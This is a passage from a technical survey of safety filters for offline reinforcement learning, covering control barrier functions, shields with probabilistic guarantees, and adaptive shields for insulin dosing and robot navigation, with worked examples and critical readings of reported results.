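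A safety layer can instead treat unfamiliar states as unsafe and steer the system away from them. The cost model is then used less often on states where its predictions are unreliable. This approach also suits logs that contain no violations, because the unfamiliar states serve as the unsafe examples.

The remaining remedy acts on the policy and leaves the critic alone. *Behaviour regularisation* keeps the policy's actions close to those in the log, for instance by minimising

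$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2-\lambda\,Q_r(s,\hat a),$$

where $a$ is the logged action, $\hat a$ the policy's action and $Q_r$ the estimated reward. At the minimum, $\hat a$ differs from $a$ by $\lambda/2$ times the slope of $Q_r$. If $\lambda=0.2$ and the slope never exceeds 1.5, the policy moves at most 0.15 from the logged action. If the cost critic's slope is at most 2, the estimated cost can then rise by at most 0.3. This limits how much a critic's error can matter, but it doesn't help with what Yao and colleagues call a tempting dataset, whose behaviour policy itself broke the limit.

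### Conservative control barrier functions

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, lower the safety scores of unfamiliar states without declaring those states unsafe. Their filter uses a *control barrier function*, which gives each state $x$ a score $B(x)$. The score is negative in unsafe states, and in every state of the region where the filter operates, some available control $u$ must satisfy

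$$\dot B(x,u)+\alpha B(x)\ge 0,$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which the score changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of $B$ that are zero at zero.) Like the earlier condition on the remaining margin in discrete steps, this lets the score fall only slowly when it is close to zero. At zero it may not fall at all. A system that starts with a non-negative score and always obeys the condition therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

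Because a suitable control must always exist, the function has to account for future danger as well as the current state. For example, a car five metres from a wall must already have a negative score if it is moving too fast to brake in time.

If the dynamics have the form $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, then $\dot B=\nabla B(x)^\top(f(x)+g(x)u)$, which is linear in the control and already includes the drift through $f$. The closest control that satisfies the condition then has the same closed form as the correction in Dalal and colleagues' layer, as long as no actuator bound is active.

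Tabbara and Sibai train a neural network for $B$ from a log in which each state has a safe or unsafe label. They fit a model of the dynamics to the same log. The ordinary part of the loss makes scores positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It also makes the barrier condition hold for logged actions that led to safe states and, in some tasks, fail for those that led to unsafe states. The new term is

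$$\mathcal L_c=\frac{w_c}{N}\sum_{x\ \text{safe}}\tau\ln\sum_{v}\exp\!\Big(\frac{B(x'_v)}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $N$ is the number of safe states in the log. For each of them, the algorithm samples actions $v$ at random, predicts the next states $x'_v$ with the dynamics model, and pushes their scores down. The logged next state is in the sum as well, but the ordinary loss holds its score up. The other states have less support, so their scores fall relative to the logged ones.

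The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so the highest scores get the strongest push. With $\tau=0.7$ and two sampled states scoring 0.9 and 0.2, the first gets 73 per cent of the push. Targeting high scores is sensible because an undeserved one would let a dangerous action through.

Tabbara and Sibai tested their filter in four environments. In one, an agent steered around a circular obstacle, and in another it did the same task from 64-by-64-pixel overhead images. The other two were running and swimming robots, Hopper and Swimmer, with speed limits. They compared the filter to the same barrier without the new term and to an earlier filter, the in-distribution barrier function. In the speed tasks they also ran FISOR, which learns a policy instead of a filter.

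In the plain obstacle task, the new term made no difference to safety. A controller that imitated all the data collided in 21.8 per cent of episodes without a filter and in none with either the ordinary or the conservative barrier. The two barriers gave different results in the image task. Each cell gives the percentage of episodes that reached the goal and the percentage with a collision, and an episode can count towards both.

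| Controller | No filter | Ordinary barrier | Conservative barrier | In-distribution barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates all data | 98 / 36 | 68 / 6 | 86 / 0 | 96 / 14 |
| Imitates safe data only | 92 / 22 | 78 / 16 | 94 / 0 | 98 / 10 |
| Heads for the goal | not reported | 34 / 20 | 58 / 4 | 94 / 80 |

Each figure comes from 50 runs, so the true collision rate could be as high as about 6 per cent even when no collisions occurred.

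For the speed tasks, the next table averages results over five controllers, except for FISOR, which is its own policy. A cost of 1 means 20 unsafe steps per episode.

| | No filter | Ordinary barrier | Conservative barrier | In-distribution barrier | FISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, cost | 1.49 | 2.34 | 0.59 | 5.1 | 0.01 |
| Swimmer, reward | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.39 | −0.08 |
| Hopper, cost | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 2.23 | 0.03 |
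| Hopper, reward | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

The conservative barrier was the only filter that lowered cost in both tasks, and it reduced reward only slightly. But a cost of 0.59 still means about 12 unsafe steps per episode, too many for an operator with a strict per-step limit. With one of the five controllers, the average cost stayed above 1 in both tasks.

The figures are probably also a little flattering. For each trained barrier in the speed tasks, Tabbara and Sibai chose the best settings for the new term and the best checkpoint. They don't describe how they chose, but if it involved running the filters, an operator with only a log couldn't do the same. (They tuned the in-distribution barrier's main setting in the same way, so the comparison between the two is fairer than the absolute numbers.)

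### Earlier filters that avoid unfamiliar states

The in-distribution barrier function, which Castañeda and colleagues published in 2023, needs only safe trajectories. The method first trains a policy to imitate the log. It then samples random actions from each logged state and computes their probability density under this policy. If an action's density is below a threshold $p$, the method labels the resulting state "unsafe" and adds it to the dataset. Finally, it trains an ordinary barrier function on the enlarged dataset.

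This filter suits an industrial log better than the conservative barrier, which needs labelled examples of unsafe states. Its weakness is the labelling, because a random action over a tenth of a second may lead to a state almost identical to one that another logged trajectory visited safely. The network then gets contradictory labels for neighbouring points. Tabbara and Sibai attribute the poor results in the plain obstacle task to this problem, since the trajectories there lay close together. With this filter, the controller that imitated all the data reached the goal in 9.6 per cent of episodes.

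The filter is also sensitive to $p$, which is not easy to tune. In Hopper, the average cost rose from 2.00 at $p=0.1$ to 2.50 at $10^{-4}$, then fell to 1.30 at $10^{-8}$. A larger network lowered all three costs to between 0.77 and 1.22 but changed their ranking.

*Lyapunov density models*, which Kang and colleagues introduced in 2022, also aim to keep a system in states that are common in the data. A density model estimates how common a state is, but it can't tell whether that state leads to rare ones, as the top of an icy slope might. Kang and colleagues therefore combine it with a control Lyapunov function, a control-theory tool for showing that a system can be steered towards a region and kept there. Here, the region is the part of the state space where the data are dense. A filter of this kind keeps the system in familiar states, but those states can still be dangerous, so it protects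 the plant only as well as the old controller that produced the data did.

### Learning a barrier from logged values

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, object that these filters stay too close to the data and don't reason about where the system is heading. Their method learns the barrier from a recursion,

$$B(x_t)=\min\Big\{\ell(x_t),\ \max_{u}B(x_{t+1})\Big\},$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the current safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle. The score of a state is thus the smallest margin on the best path from there. If the margins along an icy slope are 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2 and the robot can't leave it, all four states score −0.2. If it can leave at the second state and keep a margin of 0.4, the first two states score 0.4.

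The maximum over controls raises the same problem as the Bellman update, because the best control may be missing from the log. Tayal and colleagues replace the maximum with an expectile over logged transitions, this time weighted towards high scores. They also mix in the current margin through a discount factor close to 1, since otherwise a network that gave every state the same low score would satisfy the recursion. The method needs a dynamics model only at run time, to compute the correction.

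One weakness of the expectile is that it doesn't separate good choices from good luck. If every logged robot took the same action on a slippery floor and half of them happened to stay upright, an expectile over next states would give more weight to the half that stayed upright. Tayal and colleagues chose the expectile over a strict maximum partly to reduce this problem, but it doesn't remove it. A method that first averages the outcomes of each action and then takes the expectile over actions is less affected by luck.

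The filter was tested on a simulated car that moves at a constant 0.6 units per second and can be controlled only by steering. At its maximum turning rate of 1 radian per second, its turning circle has a radius of 0.6, three times the obstacle's radius, so it can't avoid the obstacle by swerving at the last moment. The log contained 1,500 trajectories with random steering. All the filters corrected the same imitating controller. "Safe starting region" is the share of the state space from which the method can start safely.

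| Method | Safe episodes | Reward | Safe starting region |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 48.9% | 20.5 | 42.5% |
| Ordinary barrier | 92.5% | 44.6 | 81.9% |
| In-distribution barrier | 92.9% | 48.2 | 83.3% |
| Conservative barrier | 93.6% | 49.7 | 90.9% |
| FISOR (own policy) | 95.8% | 52.3 | 90.1% |
| V-OCBF | 98.3% | 54.9 | 92.6% |

The in-distribution barrier did about as well as the conservative one in this comparison, so its failures in the other comparison may be due more to the datasets and settings used there than to the idea itself. V-OCBF also had the lowest violation rates in five simulated running and swimming tasks.

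Using the true dynamics at run time instead of the learned dynamics model raised the share of safe episodes only slightly, to 99.5 per cent. When the researchers used the learned model to train the barrier, the share fell to 94.6 per cent, close to the conservative barrier's result. They attribute the drop to predictions for actions that the data don't support. The conservative barrier also trains on such predictions, which may partly explain its lower score.

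Like Dalal and colleagues' log, though, this one contained random actions from random starting points, so the test says little about narrow industrial logs.

### Offline policies with a limit at every step

Zheng and colleagues designed FISOR, which they published in 2024, around a limit at every step instead of a limit on total cost. It marks each state with $h=-1$ if the cost there is zero and $h=25$ otherwise, and defines

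$$V_h(s)=\min_\pi\max_t h(s_t),$$

the worst mark on the best possible path from $s$. A state is *feasible* if $V_h(s)\le0$, meaning that some policy can avoid every future violation. FISOR estimates this from the log with an expectile over logged actions. Its policy then has two aims. In feasible states it imitates the logged actions that promise high reward without leaving the feasible region. In infeasible states it ignores reward and imitates the actions that promise the least violation.

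The large positive mark for a violation makes the classification cautious when outcomes are random. If a path ends in a violation with probability $p$, the average mark is about $25p-(1-p)$, which is positive once $p$ exceeds 1/26. A risk of roughly 4 per cent is therefore enough to class a state as infeasible.

FISOR weights logged actions exponentially by their estimated advantage over the alternatives, which magnifies estimation errors. At a temperature of 0.5, overestimating an advantage by 1 multiplies the weight by about 7.4. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* proposes FOCAL, which keeps FISOR's feasibility estimate but replaces the weighted imitation with behaviour regularisation. The policy moves from the logged action towards higher estimated reward in feasible states and towards lower estimated hazard in infeasible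 ones, so no single update trades reward against hazard.

In use, FOCAL filters candidate actions much as SQRL does, but then picks the passing action with the highest estimated reward. A generative network produces the candidates from random numbers, with 16 candidates in some of the tests. As the state gets closer to a predicted violation, FOCAL draws these numbers from a narrower range, which keeps the candidates closer to typical logged behaviour.

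The evaluation covered 26 simulated tasks with three training runs each. Each table cell gives the average normalised reward and the cost relative to the limit.

| Tasks | Imitation of the log | FISOR | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 navigation and speed-limit tasks | 0.49 / 7.67 | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.47 / 0.39 |
| 8 running and circling tasks | 0.72 / 10.58 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.54 / 0.17 |
| 9 driving tasks | 0.40 / 3.21 | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

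FISOR and FOCAL both met the limit in every task, which was an average of 5 or 10 unsafe steps per episode. Meeting an average limit doesn't show that either method kept to a limit at every step, and in FOCAL's own analysis, its hazard critic classed some unsafe actions as feasible. FOCAL was much faster, taking 1.4 seconds for 1,000 steps of a walking task compared with about 18 for FISOR, whose policy builds each action through repeated denoising.

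One smaller result suggests that staying close to the logged data doesn't guarantee safety. In a drone task, fixing the range of the random numbers at a tenth of its normal width, rather than at the full width, raised the cost from 0.80 to 1.33. Adapting the range to the state gave a cost of 0.58.

### Shields with a high-probability guarantee

None of the learned filters so far has a guarantee that holds despite errors in the model. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) provides one for problems with a finite number of states and actions. Its *shield* is a table of the actions allowed in each state.

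The construction starts by counting. If the log contains the pair $(s,a)$ $N$ times, the observed frequency of each next state is an estimate of its probability, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

that holds with probability at least $1-\delta_T$. The algorithm then assumes the worst transition probabilities within these margins and calculates, for each action, the chance of entering an unsafe state before reaching a target if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield blocks the action if this chance is $\theta$ or more.

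Suppose the overall error probability is 0.1 and the model has 1,000 transitions, so each gets $\delta_T=0.0001$. An action with 100 examples then has a margin of about 0.22. If 2 per cent of its outcomes were unsafe, its worst-case risk is about 24 per cent, and a shield with $\theta=0.2$ blocks it. With 10,000 examples, the margin is 0.022, the worst-case risk is about 4 per cent, and the shield allows it.

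Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 0.9 in this example, every action the shield allows has a true risk of at most $\theta$. They combine the shield with *safe policy improvement*, a family of methods for finding a policy at least nearly as good as the old one. The version they focus on keeps the old policy's behaviour wherever the log has too few examples. They also apply the shield to the old policy, since it may be unsafe.

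The guarantee requires someone to specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, but not how likely each transition is. Every state must also have at least one action that passes the threshold. If a state has none, the algorithm allows the least risky actions available, and the proof no longer applies. Margins are wide when the log is small, so this may happen often.

The shield's most important limitation is that it ignores past risk. For example, if an action has a 10 per cent chance of an immediate violation and otherwise returns the agent to a perfectly safe state, a shield with $\theta=0.2$ allows it every time. After ten repetitions, the chance of at least one violation is 65 per cent. Galesloot and colleagues say that they disregard past risk to keep the computation tractable, but an operator who read $\theta$ as the total risk could badly underestimate the chance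 of a violation.

The experiments covered four simulated problems, with 1,000 repetitions for each size of log. The largest problem was a version of Pacman with about 118,000 states. With small logs, the shielded methods generally earned more reward than the same methods without a shield, and the difference shrank as the logs grew. For every size of log in Pacman, the average of the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs. In Frozen Lake, where an agent has to cross an 8-by-8 grid with holes in the ice, the shielded policies almost never risked falling into a hole, but with small logs they didn't reach the goal either.

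*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) compares a shield built from estimated probabilities alone with shields built from intervals around those estimates, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. The shield without these margins often missed the required safety level with small and moderate samples. The interval shields met it, although they sometimes couldn't be built when there were too few samples. The shields also track how much risk the policy has already used up, so the limit applies to the whole run. The samples came from a simulator that could try every action in every state, whereas a log contains only the actions that were taken.

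### What caution costs

With any of these methods, a cautious layer may block safe and useful actions just because the old controller never tried them.

In a safety layer, this can even cause violations. In the earlier server room, the temperature rises by 0.3°C per step with the fans off, and each percentage point of fan speed lowers it by 0.01°C. The log covers only speeds near 40 per cent. Suppose an engineer has a correct cost model but makes it pessimistic by adding 0.01°C to the prediction for each point of distance from 40 per cent. At 24.7°C, with an enforced limit of 24.5°C, the layer sees the following:

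| Fan speed | Actual next temperature | Pessimistic prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24.8°C | 25.0°C |
| 40% | 24.6°C | 24.6°C |
| 60% | 24.4°C | 24.6°C |
| 100% | 24.0°C | 24.6°C |

The penalty is useful at 20 per cent. Above 40 per cent it cancels the whole benefit of extra cooling, so the layer finds no safe action and has no reason to speed up the fans. A larger penalty would make it choose 40 per cent. The engineer knows that more cooling doesn't heat the room, which the log doesn't show, and could drop the penalty for increases in cooling.

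Tabbara and Sibai tested an extreme form of caution in their speed tasks by labelling as unsafe every state that a random action could reach from a safe logged state. The average cost in Swimmer rose from 1.49 without a filter to 6.92 with a medium-sized network and 6.63 with a larger one. In Hopper it rose from 0.74 to 1.02 and 1.90 respectively. This supports the objection, but they also use it in their reply, since their own method only lowers the scores of unfamiliar states relative to familiar ones. That method reduced reward only slightly, from 0.32 to 0.30 in Swimmer and from 0.29 to 0.28 in Hopper. The loss was larger in the image task, where the controller that imitated all the data reached the goal in 86 per cent of episodes instead of 98.

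Tayal and colleagues still consider the conservative barrier too cautious and write that such filters often substantially underestimate the safe region. Their car experiment only weakly supports this. The safe starting region was 90.9 per cent with the conservative barrier and 92.6 per cent with their own, a much smaller gap than between either one and the in-distribution barrier.

FISOR's lost reward looks more serious, but caution may not explain all of it. In Hopper's speed-limit task, FISOR earned a reward of 0.14 with a cost of 0.55, while FOCAL, which estimates feasibility the same way, earned 0.83 with no cost. Most of the lost reward there apparently came from how FISOR turned its estimates into a policy. Swimmer is a better example of excessive caution. FISOR earned −0.04 and FOCAL 0.13, while LSPC, another offline method, earned 0.62 and met the cost limit on average, although its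 cost varied widely between runs.

The shields can become less cautious as data accumulate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that low reward with few samples is a typical limitation of worst-case methods, but with many samples their results came close to those of a shield that knew the true probabilities. Galesloot and colleagues found that with large logs the shield didn't stop their methods from finding near-optimal policies. But the margin for an action shrinks only when the log gains examples of that action, so more records from a controller that never runs the fans above 40 per cent wouldn't reduce the margin at 60 per cent.

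## Testing and adapting safety layers under changed conditions

Pessimism can account for actions missing from the log, but not for dynamics that differ from those in the log, as may happen with a new patient, a heavier load or a slippery floor.

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers patient A's blood glucose by 40 mg/dL and patient B's by 70. A model fitted to A's records predicts that 1.5 units will lower a reading of 150 to 90. In B, the same dose lowers it to 45, well below the usual lower limit of 70. Testing the model on more of A's records wouldn't reveal the problem, and adding B's records to the training data wouldn't fix it if the model's only inputs are the reading and the dose. With equal amounts of data from both patients, the model would learn an average effect of 55 per unit, which is too high for A and too low for B.

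Here the probability of the next state, $P(s'\mid s,a,\theta)$, also depends on hidden conditions $\theta$, such as insulin sensitivity, payload or friction. A safety layer could prepare for the worst plausible $\theta$, but treating everyone like patient B would leave patient A with too little insulin. It could instead estimate $\theta$ from the patient's or machine's recent responses.

### A policy trained on one patient

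*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests how well safety learned on one patient carries over to others. The simulator has ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults, who differ in weight, insulin sensitivity and how fast they absorb food and insulin. Each can have type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, or type 2 with or without one. Every five minutes the policy receives 14 inputs, including a noisy glucose reading, the insulin still active and the time until the next meal, but not the patient's physiological parameters. It then recommends an insulin dose and an amount of carbohydrate.

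For each age group and diabetes type, the researchers trained eight safe learning algorithms on one patient and tested them on the other nine without further training. Their main measure was time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

Seven of the algorithms achieved 83 to 89 per cent on the training patients but 74 to 78 per cent on the new ones. Each lost between 8 and 13 points, and ten points is almost two and a half hours a day. A clinical risk index, which should stay below 5, rose from 3.3–4.8 to 5.7–6.6. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, had already failed in training, where it achieved 37 per cent.

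Training on only one patient makes this a hard test. A developer with a simulator could train on many patients, which might narrow the gap, but the study doesn't measure by how much.

### Forecasting the effect of each dose

Kwon and colleagues then added a predictive shield, a safety layer that forecasts glucose up to two hours ahead. Its forecasting model contains several learned patterns of glucose change and combines them differently for each patient. The weights $w$ minimise

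$$\lVert Gw-y\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $y$ holds the glucose changes in the patient's recent records and each column of $G$ holds the changes that one pattern would have predicted. The second term keeps the weights small. Solving this takes no retraining.

The shield takes the policy's most probable insulin doses, pairs each with every meal size and forecasts the resulting glucose levels. It penalises a pair if the lowest forecast is below 80 mg/dL or the highest is above a limit set somewhat under 180. The gap between 80 and the clinical limit of 70 allows for forecast errors. If the probability that the forecast is more than 10 mg/dL too high is at most $\alpha$, then an action that passes the lower check keeps glucose at or above 70 over the forecast period with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

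The penalty makes an action less likely without ruling it out. The smallest penalty multiplies the action's relative probability by $e^{-5}$, or about 0.0067. If the policy gave an unsafe dose a probability of 90 per cent and a safe one 10 per cent, the shielded policy would still choose the unsafe dose about 6 per cent of the time, and the guarantee doesn't cover those choices.

The researchers also tested a shield with fixed rules. It blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, forces the patient to eat when it is below 70, and forces a dose above 250 unless much insulin is still active. The table shows results on new patients for PPO-Lag, the Lagrangian version of PPO. (The event columns don't measure time, so rows don't add up to 100.)

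| Diabetes type | Shield | Time in range (%) | Low-glucose events (%) | High-glucose events (%) | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | None | 78.7 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 5.49 |
| Type 1 | Fixed rules | 73.2 | 3.5 | 14.2 | 9.35 |
| Type 1 | Forecasts | 85.8 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.90 |
| Type 2, pump | None | 80.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 4.85 |
| Type 2, pump | Fixed rules | 72.6 | 3.7 | 10.4 | 8.23 |
| Type 2, pump | Forecasts | 93.6 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 2.53 |

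The fixed rules prevented low glucose but caused high glucose. A forced dose could lower glucose too far, which triggered forced eating, which raised glucose again. The forecasts largely avoided this cycle because they included the delayed effect of each dose.

Across all eight algorithms, the predictive shield changed time in range by −0.2 to +8 points in type 1 diabetes and by +2 to +14 points in type 2 with a pump. Without a pump, the gains ranged from 1 to 12 points, but glucose became more variable with three algorithms, probably because of emergency carbohydrates. PCPO still performed poorly in every setting because the shield can only choose among actions the policy proposes.

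The forecasts are much less accurate on new patients than the slack assumes. In the main accuracy test, the model's root-mean-square error was 4.4 mg/dL, and the researchers set the slack at about twice that. In a separate test on unseen patients, the mean absolute error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 mg/dL for children with type 1. For those children, the average error is three times the slack, so the guarantee's assumption is hard to believe. The shield still helped overall, perhaps because a rough forecast is enough to identify the most dangerous doses. But an average over age groups can hide a group for whom the shield works badly.

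Personal weights reduced the forecast error by only 1 to 10 per cent compared with one fixed set for each diabetes type. That probably understates their value, because the fixed set was an average over the test patients, which nobody would have for a new patient in practice.

The shield also helped when patients ignored some recommendations. It raised PPO-Lag's time in range by 5.6 points with full compliance and by 5.0 points when patients followed only half the recommendations. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the penalty that gave the best time in range in each case. The forecasts made evaluation 33 to 41 times slower, which matters less when decisions are five minutes apart.

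### Estimating payload and friction while moving

Two of the same researchers had earlier worked on a similar approach for robots. Kwon, Topcu and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, predict the next state as a weighted sum,

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

The functions $g_i$ are neural networks trained in advance on a million transitions and then left unchanged. Least squares finds the weights $b_i$ from the robot's recent transitions. Those weights represent the hidden conditions, and the policy receives them as extra inputs.

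For example, a model of a cart might use two hand-made functions, thrust $a$ and speed $v$, and predict that the speed changes by $b_1a-b_2v$ in each step. If a thrust of 1 from rest raises the speed by 0.5, then $b_1=0.5$. If the cart loses 0.2 when coasting at a speed of 1, then $b_2=0.2$. If someone then loads the cart and the same thrust from rest adds only 0.25, the estimate of $b_1$ drops to 0.25.

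Recent experience, like a log, has to vary to determine $b_1$ and $b_2$ separately. If a cart holds a speed of 1 with a thrust of 0.4, we learn only that $b_2=0.4\,b_1$, which fits either a light cart with high friction or a heavy one with low friction.

The shield first checks whether the robot is so far from danger that no action could cause a violation in one step. If it isn't, the shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts the next state for each and computes

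$$\text{score}(a)=\text{predicted clearance}-2\,\Gamma_t,$$

where clearance is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the required safety distance. The margin $\Gamma_t$ comes from *conformal prediction*, a method that sets error margins by ranking past errors. The factor of 2 allows for an error in the robot's position and another in the obstacle's.

With 100 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 2 per cent, the basic method uses the 99th smallest error as the margin. If that is 0.03 metres, an action with a predicted clearance of 0.08 metres scores 0.02 and passes, while one with 0.05 metres scores −0.01 and fails. The shield picks at random among the highest-scoring actions that pass. If none passes, it picks the action with the highest score.

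Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon(1-\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the failure rate of the error margin and $\bar\epsilon$ is how often no action passes. With $\delta=0.02$ and $\bar\epsilon=0.1$, the bound is about 12 per cent. Even with $\bar\epsilon=0$, it would allow 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000, so it doesn't enforce a limit at every step.

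The experiments used two simulated robots in four navigation tasks. At the start of each episode, gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction were multiplied by random factors. These factors were between 0.3 and 1.7 in training. In the shifted tests, they were mostly between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and three of the tasks also had extra hazards. The competing methods received the true factors, while the adaptive method had to infer them. The adaptive method combined the shield with SRO, a training objective that discourages actions with high estimated future cost.

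Under the shifted conditions, the combined method balanced high reward with few violations in every task, while most of the other methods became unsafe or earned little reward. The paper plots these results without giving exact figures. It gives figures for the training conditions, where the results are less clear-cut. The table shows the percentage of unsafe steps for the simpler robot. RCPO is the base algorithm, and the last column gives the range across four settings for the number of sampled actions.

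| Task | RCPO | With SRO | With SRO and shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 2.50 | 2.37 | 1.96–2.34 |
| Button | 1.69 | 1.77 | 1.58–2.43 |
| Push | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.51–0.90 |
| Circle | 2.47 | 1.55 | 1.38–2.16 |

The shield clearly helped only in the Goal task. Sampling more actions had no consistent effect, which the researchers attribute to randomness in the sampling and large prediction errors. When these errors are large, the highest-scoring action may not be the safest.

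The extra computation increased the time per episode by 5 to 45 per cent. The full check ran on 7 to 29 per cent of steps.

A policy can have an accurate estimate of hidden conditions, such as a slippery floor, without having learned how to act under them. Even when the researchers gave several existing algorithms the exact conditions, varying those conditions more than doubled the simpler robot's total cost during training, from 18.0 to 38.4, and cut its reward by a third.

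### Several critics and one budget

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses cost critics to keep the total cost of an episode within a budget. The policy is an *in-context* learner, a network with fixed weights that receives a record of its earlier steps and episodes as input, so its behaviour can change as the record grows.

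The shield compresses the record and the current state into a list of numbers, and several critics use this list to predict the cost of the rest of the episode. The shield takes the highest prediction for each action and subtracts it from the remaining budget $B$:

$$\text{margin}(a)=B-\max_i \hat Q_{C,i}(a).$$

Suppose the budget for an episode is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 6, so $B=4$. Three critics assess two actions:

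| Action | Three predictions | Average | Highest | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3.0, 3.3, 3.6 | 3.30 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Right | 1.8, 2.2, 5.5 | 3.17 | 5.5 | −1.5 |

Going right has a slightly lower average predicted cost, but only going left stays within the budget when judged by the highest prediction. The critics' predictions for going right differ widely, which often means that their training data contained little like it.

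The default, soft version of the shield multiplies an action's probability by $e^{-x}$, where $x$ is the predicted overspend, and then rescales. If the policy gave right a probability of 80 per cent, the predicted overspend of 1.5 gives a factor of $e^{-1.5}\approx0.22$, and the new probability is about 47 per cent. A hard version would rule out going right. The researchers prefer the soft version because a hard threshold is sensitive to errors in the critics, though the two gave similar results in most environments. The soft version's effect depends on the unit of cost, since an overspend of 0.1 lowers an action's relative probability by only about 10 per cent.

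The baseline was SCARED, an earlier method that trains an in-context policy to stay within a cost budget but doesn't check the policy's actions. After brief experience in each new task, the shielded policy earned more reward than SCARED in four of five benchmarks, and its average cost was equal or lower in all five. In a wider test, it also met most of the budgets, and most violations occurred when the budget was close to zero.

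### Keeping enough room to stop

A robot on an unfamiliar map encounters obstacles in new places, but its own dynamics may not change. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) addresses this case for a four-legged robot that measures distances in 120 directions with a laser scanner.

Their layer checks whether the robot could still stop safely after the proposed command. This check uses a simple motion model specified by the designers, so it doesn't depend on logged data. When the robot stops in this model, the commanded speed $v$ decays at a rate $k$, and the robot travels a further distance of $v/k$. At 0.8 metres per second with $k=2$ per second, that is 0.4 metres, so a robot heading for a wall 0.3 metres away would hit it before this manoeuvre could stop it.

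The layer predicts the stopping path at 20 future times and checks each against all 120 distances, which gives 2,400 conditions. It combines these with conditions on the current state, the end of the manoeuvre and the permitted commands by using a smooth version of the minimum:

$$-\frac1\kappa\ln\sum_c e^{-\kappa c}.$$

For two margins of 0.3 and 0.5 with $\kappa=10$, this gives 0.287, slightly below the smaller one. The result is never higher than the true minimum, so a positive value means every condition holds. The layer can then use one linear constraint and the same kind of closed-form projection as Dalal and colleagues, without choosing which of thousands of limits to correct. However, underestimating the minimum makes the layer somewhat more cautious than necessary. With 2,400 equal margins and $\kappa=20$, the combined value would be 0.39 too low.

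The robot trained with the layer in place and reached 90 per cent success with 31 per cent fewer transitions than the same learning algorithm without a layer, and 34 to 35 per cent fewer than versions whose layer checked only current safety. In unseen simulated environments, its success rate was up to 42.4 percentage points higher than that of CBF-RL and up to 61.4 points higher than that of SEA-Nav, two recent robot navigation methods. Success still fell to 61.4 per cent in an environment with a large shift. In real-world trials on two maps, the robot's success rates were 73.3 and 76.7 per cent. These rates measure more than safety, since a robot that stops in front of an obstacle and never reaches its goal also counts as a failure.

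Cinun and Hu train the policy by passing the exact gradient through the projection that corrects its commands. In one test, they replaced that gradient with a common approximation, which assumes that any change in the proposed command changes the executed command by the same amount. Success in the high-shift environment fell from 61.4 to 6.2 per cent.

The approximate gradient can push the policy toward useless changes. Suppose a wall limits forward speed to 0.2, the policy proposes 0.6, and the critic estimates that going faster would increase the return. The approximate gradient raises the proposal to 0.7 and then 0.8, although the robot still moves at 0.2. The exact gradient is zero in the forward direction, so only useful changes remain, such as a step to the side. Zero gradients also lose information, but in this test a misleading gradient was far worse.

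### Shared errors and late warnings

Taking the highest of several predictions helps only if the critics make different mistakes. Suppose each of three critics has a 20 per cent chance of seriously underestimating an action's cost. All three would do so 0.8 per cent of the time if their errors were independent, and 20 per cent of the time if they always made the same error. The critics in the Latent Q-Barrier method share the training data and the compressed record, so the true figure probably lies between the two. In Gao and colleagues' tests, two critics together still underestimated cost.

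Kwon and colleagues partly answer this by proving that the best margin at the next step is at least the current action's margin minus two error terms, one for inconsistency in the critics' predictions and one for error in predicting the next state. With a margin of 0.4 and error terms of 0.1 and 0.05, at least 0.25 remains. At worst, errors of this size could use up the margin in three steps. But the first term measures only whether the predictions are consistent from one step to the next, so if the critics all predict zero cost, it stays at zero until the first violation.

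The conformal margin in adaptive shielding handles shared errors better because it compares predictions with what happened, but it reacts only after errors occur. Suppose a robot has recorded 100 small errors on a dry floor and then reaches ice, where every error is large. With the basic ranking rule and a 2 per cent failure rate, the margin doesn't grow until the second large error. With 1,000 small errors on record, it doesn't grow until the 20th. The adaptive version used in the shield adjusts its threshold as errors arrive, which should help. However, the experiments changed the hidden conditions only between episodes, so they didn't test a sudden change within an episode.

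Adaptation also needs data before it can start. The adaptive shield collects errors for the first 100 steps of each episode and applies no error margin during that time. For a robot this may be a few seconds, but for a cooling plant with five-minute steps it would be more than eight hours. The diabetes shield uses fixed rules until it has enough history for a forecast. An operator could also start with a wide margin and narrow it as evidence builds up, giving up some early performance for safety.

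### When no action passes

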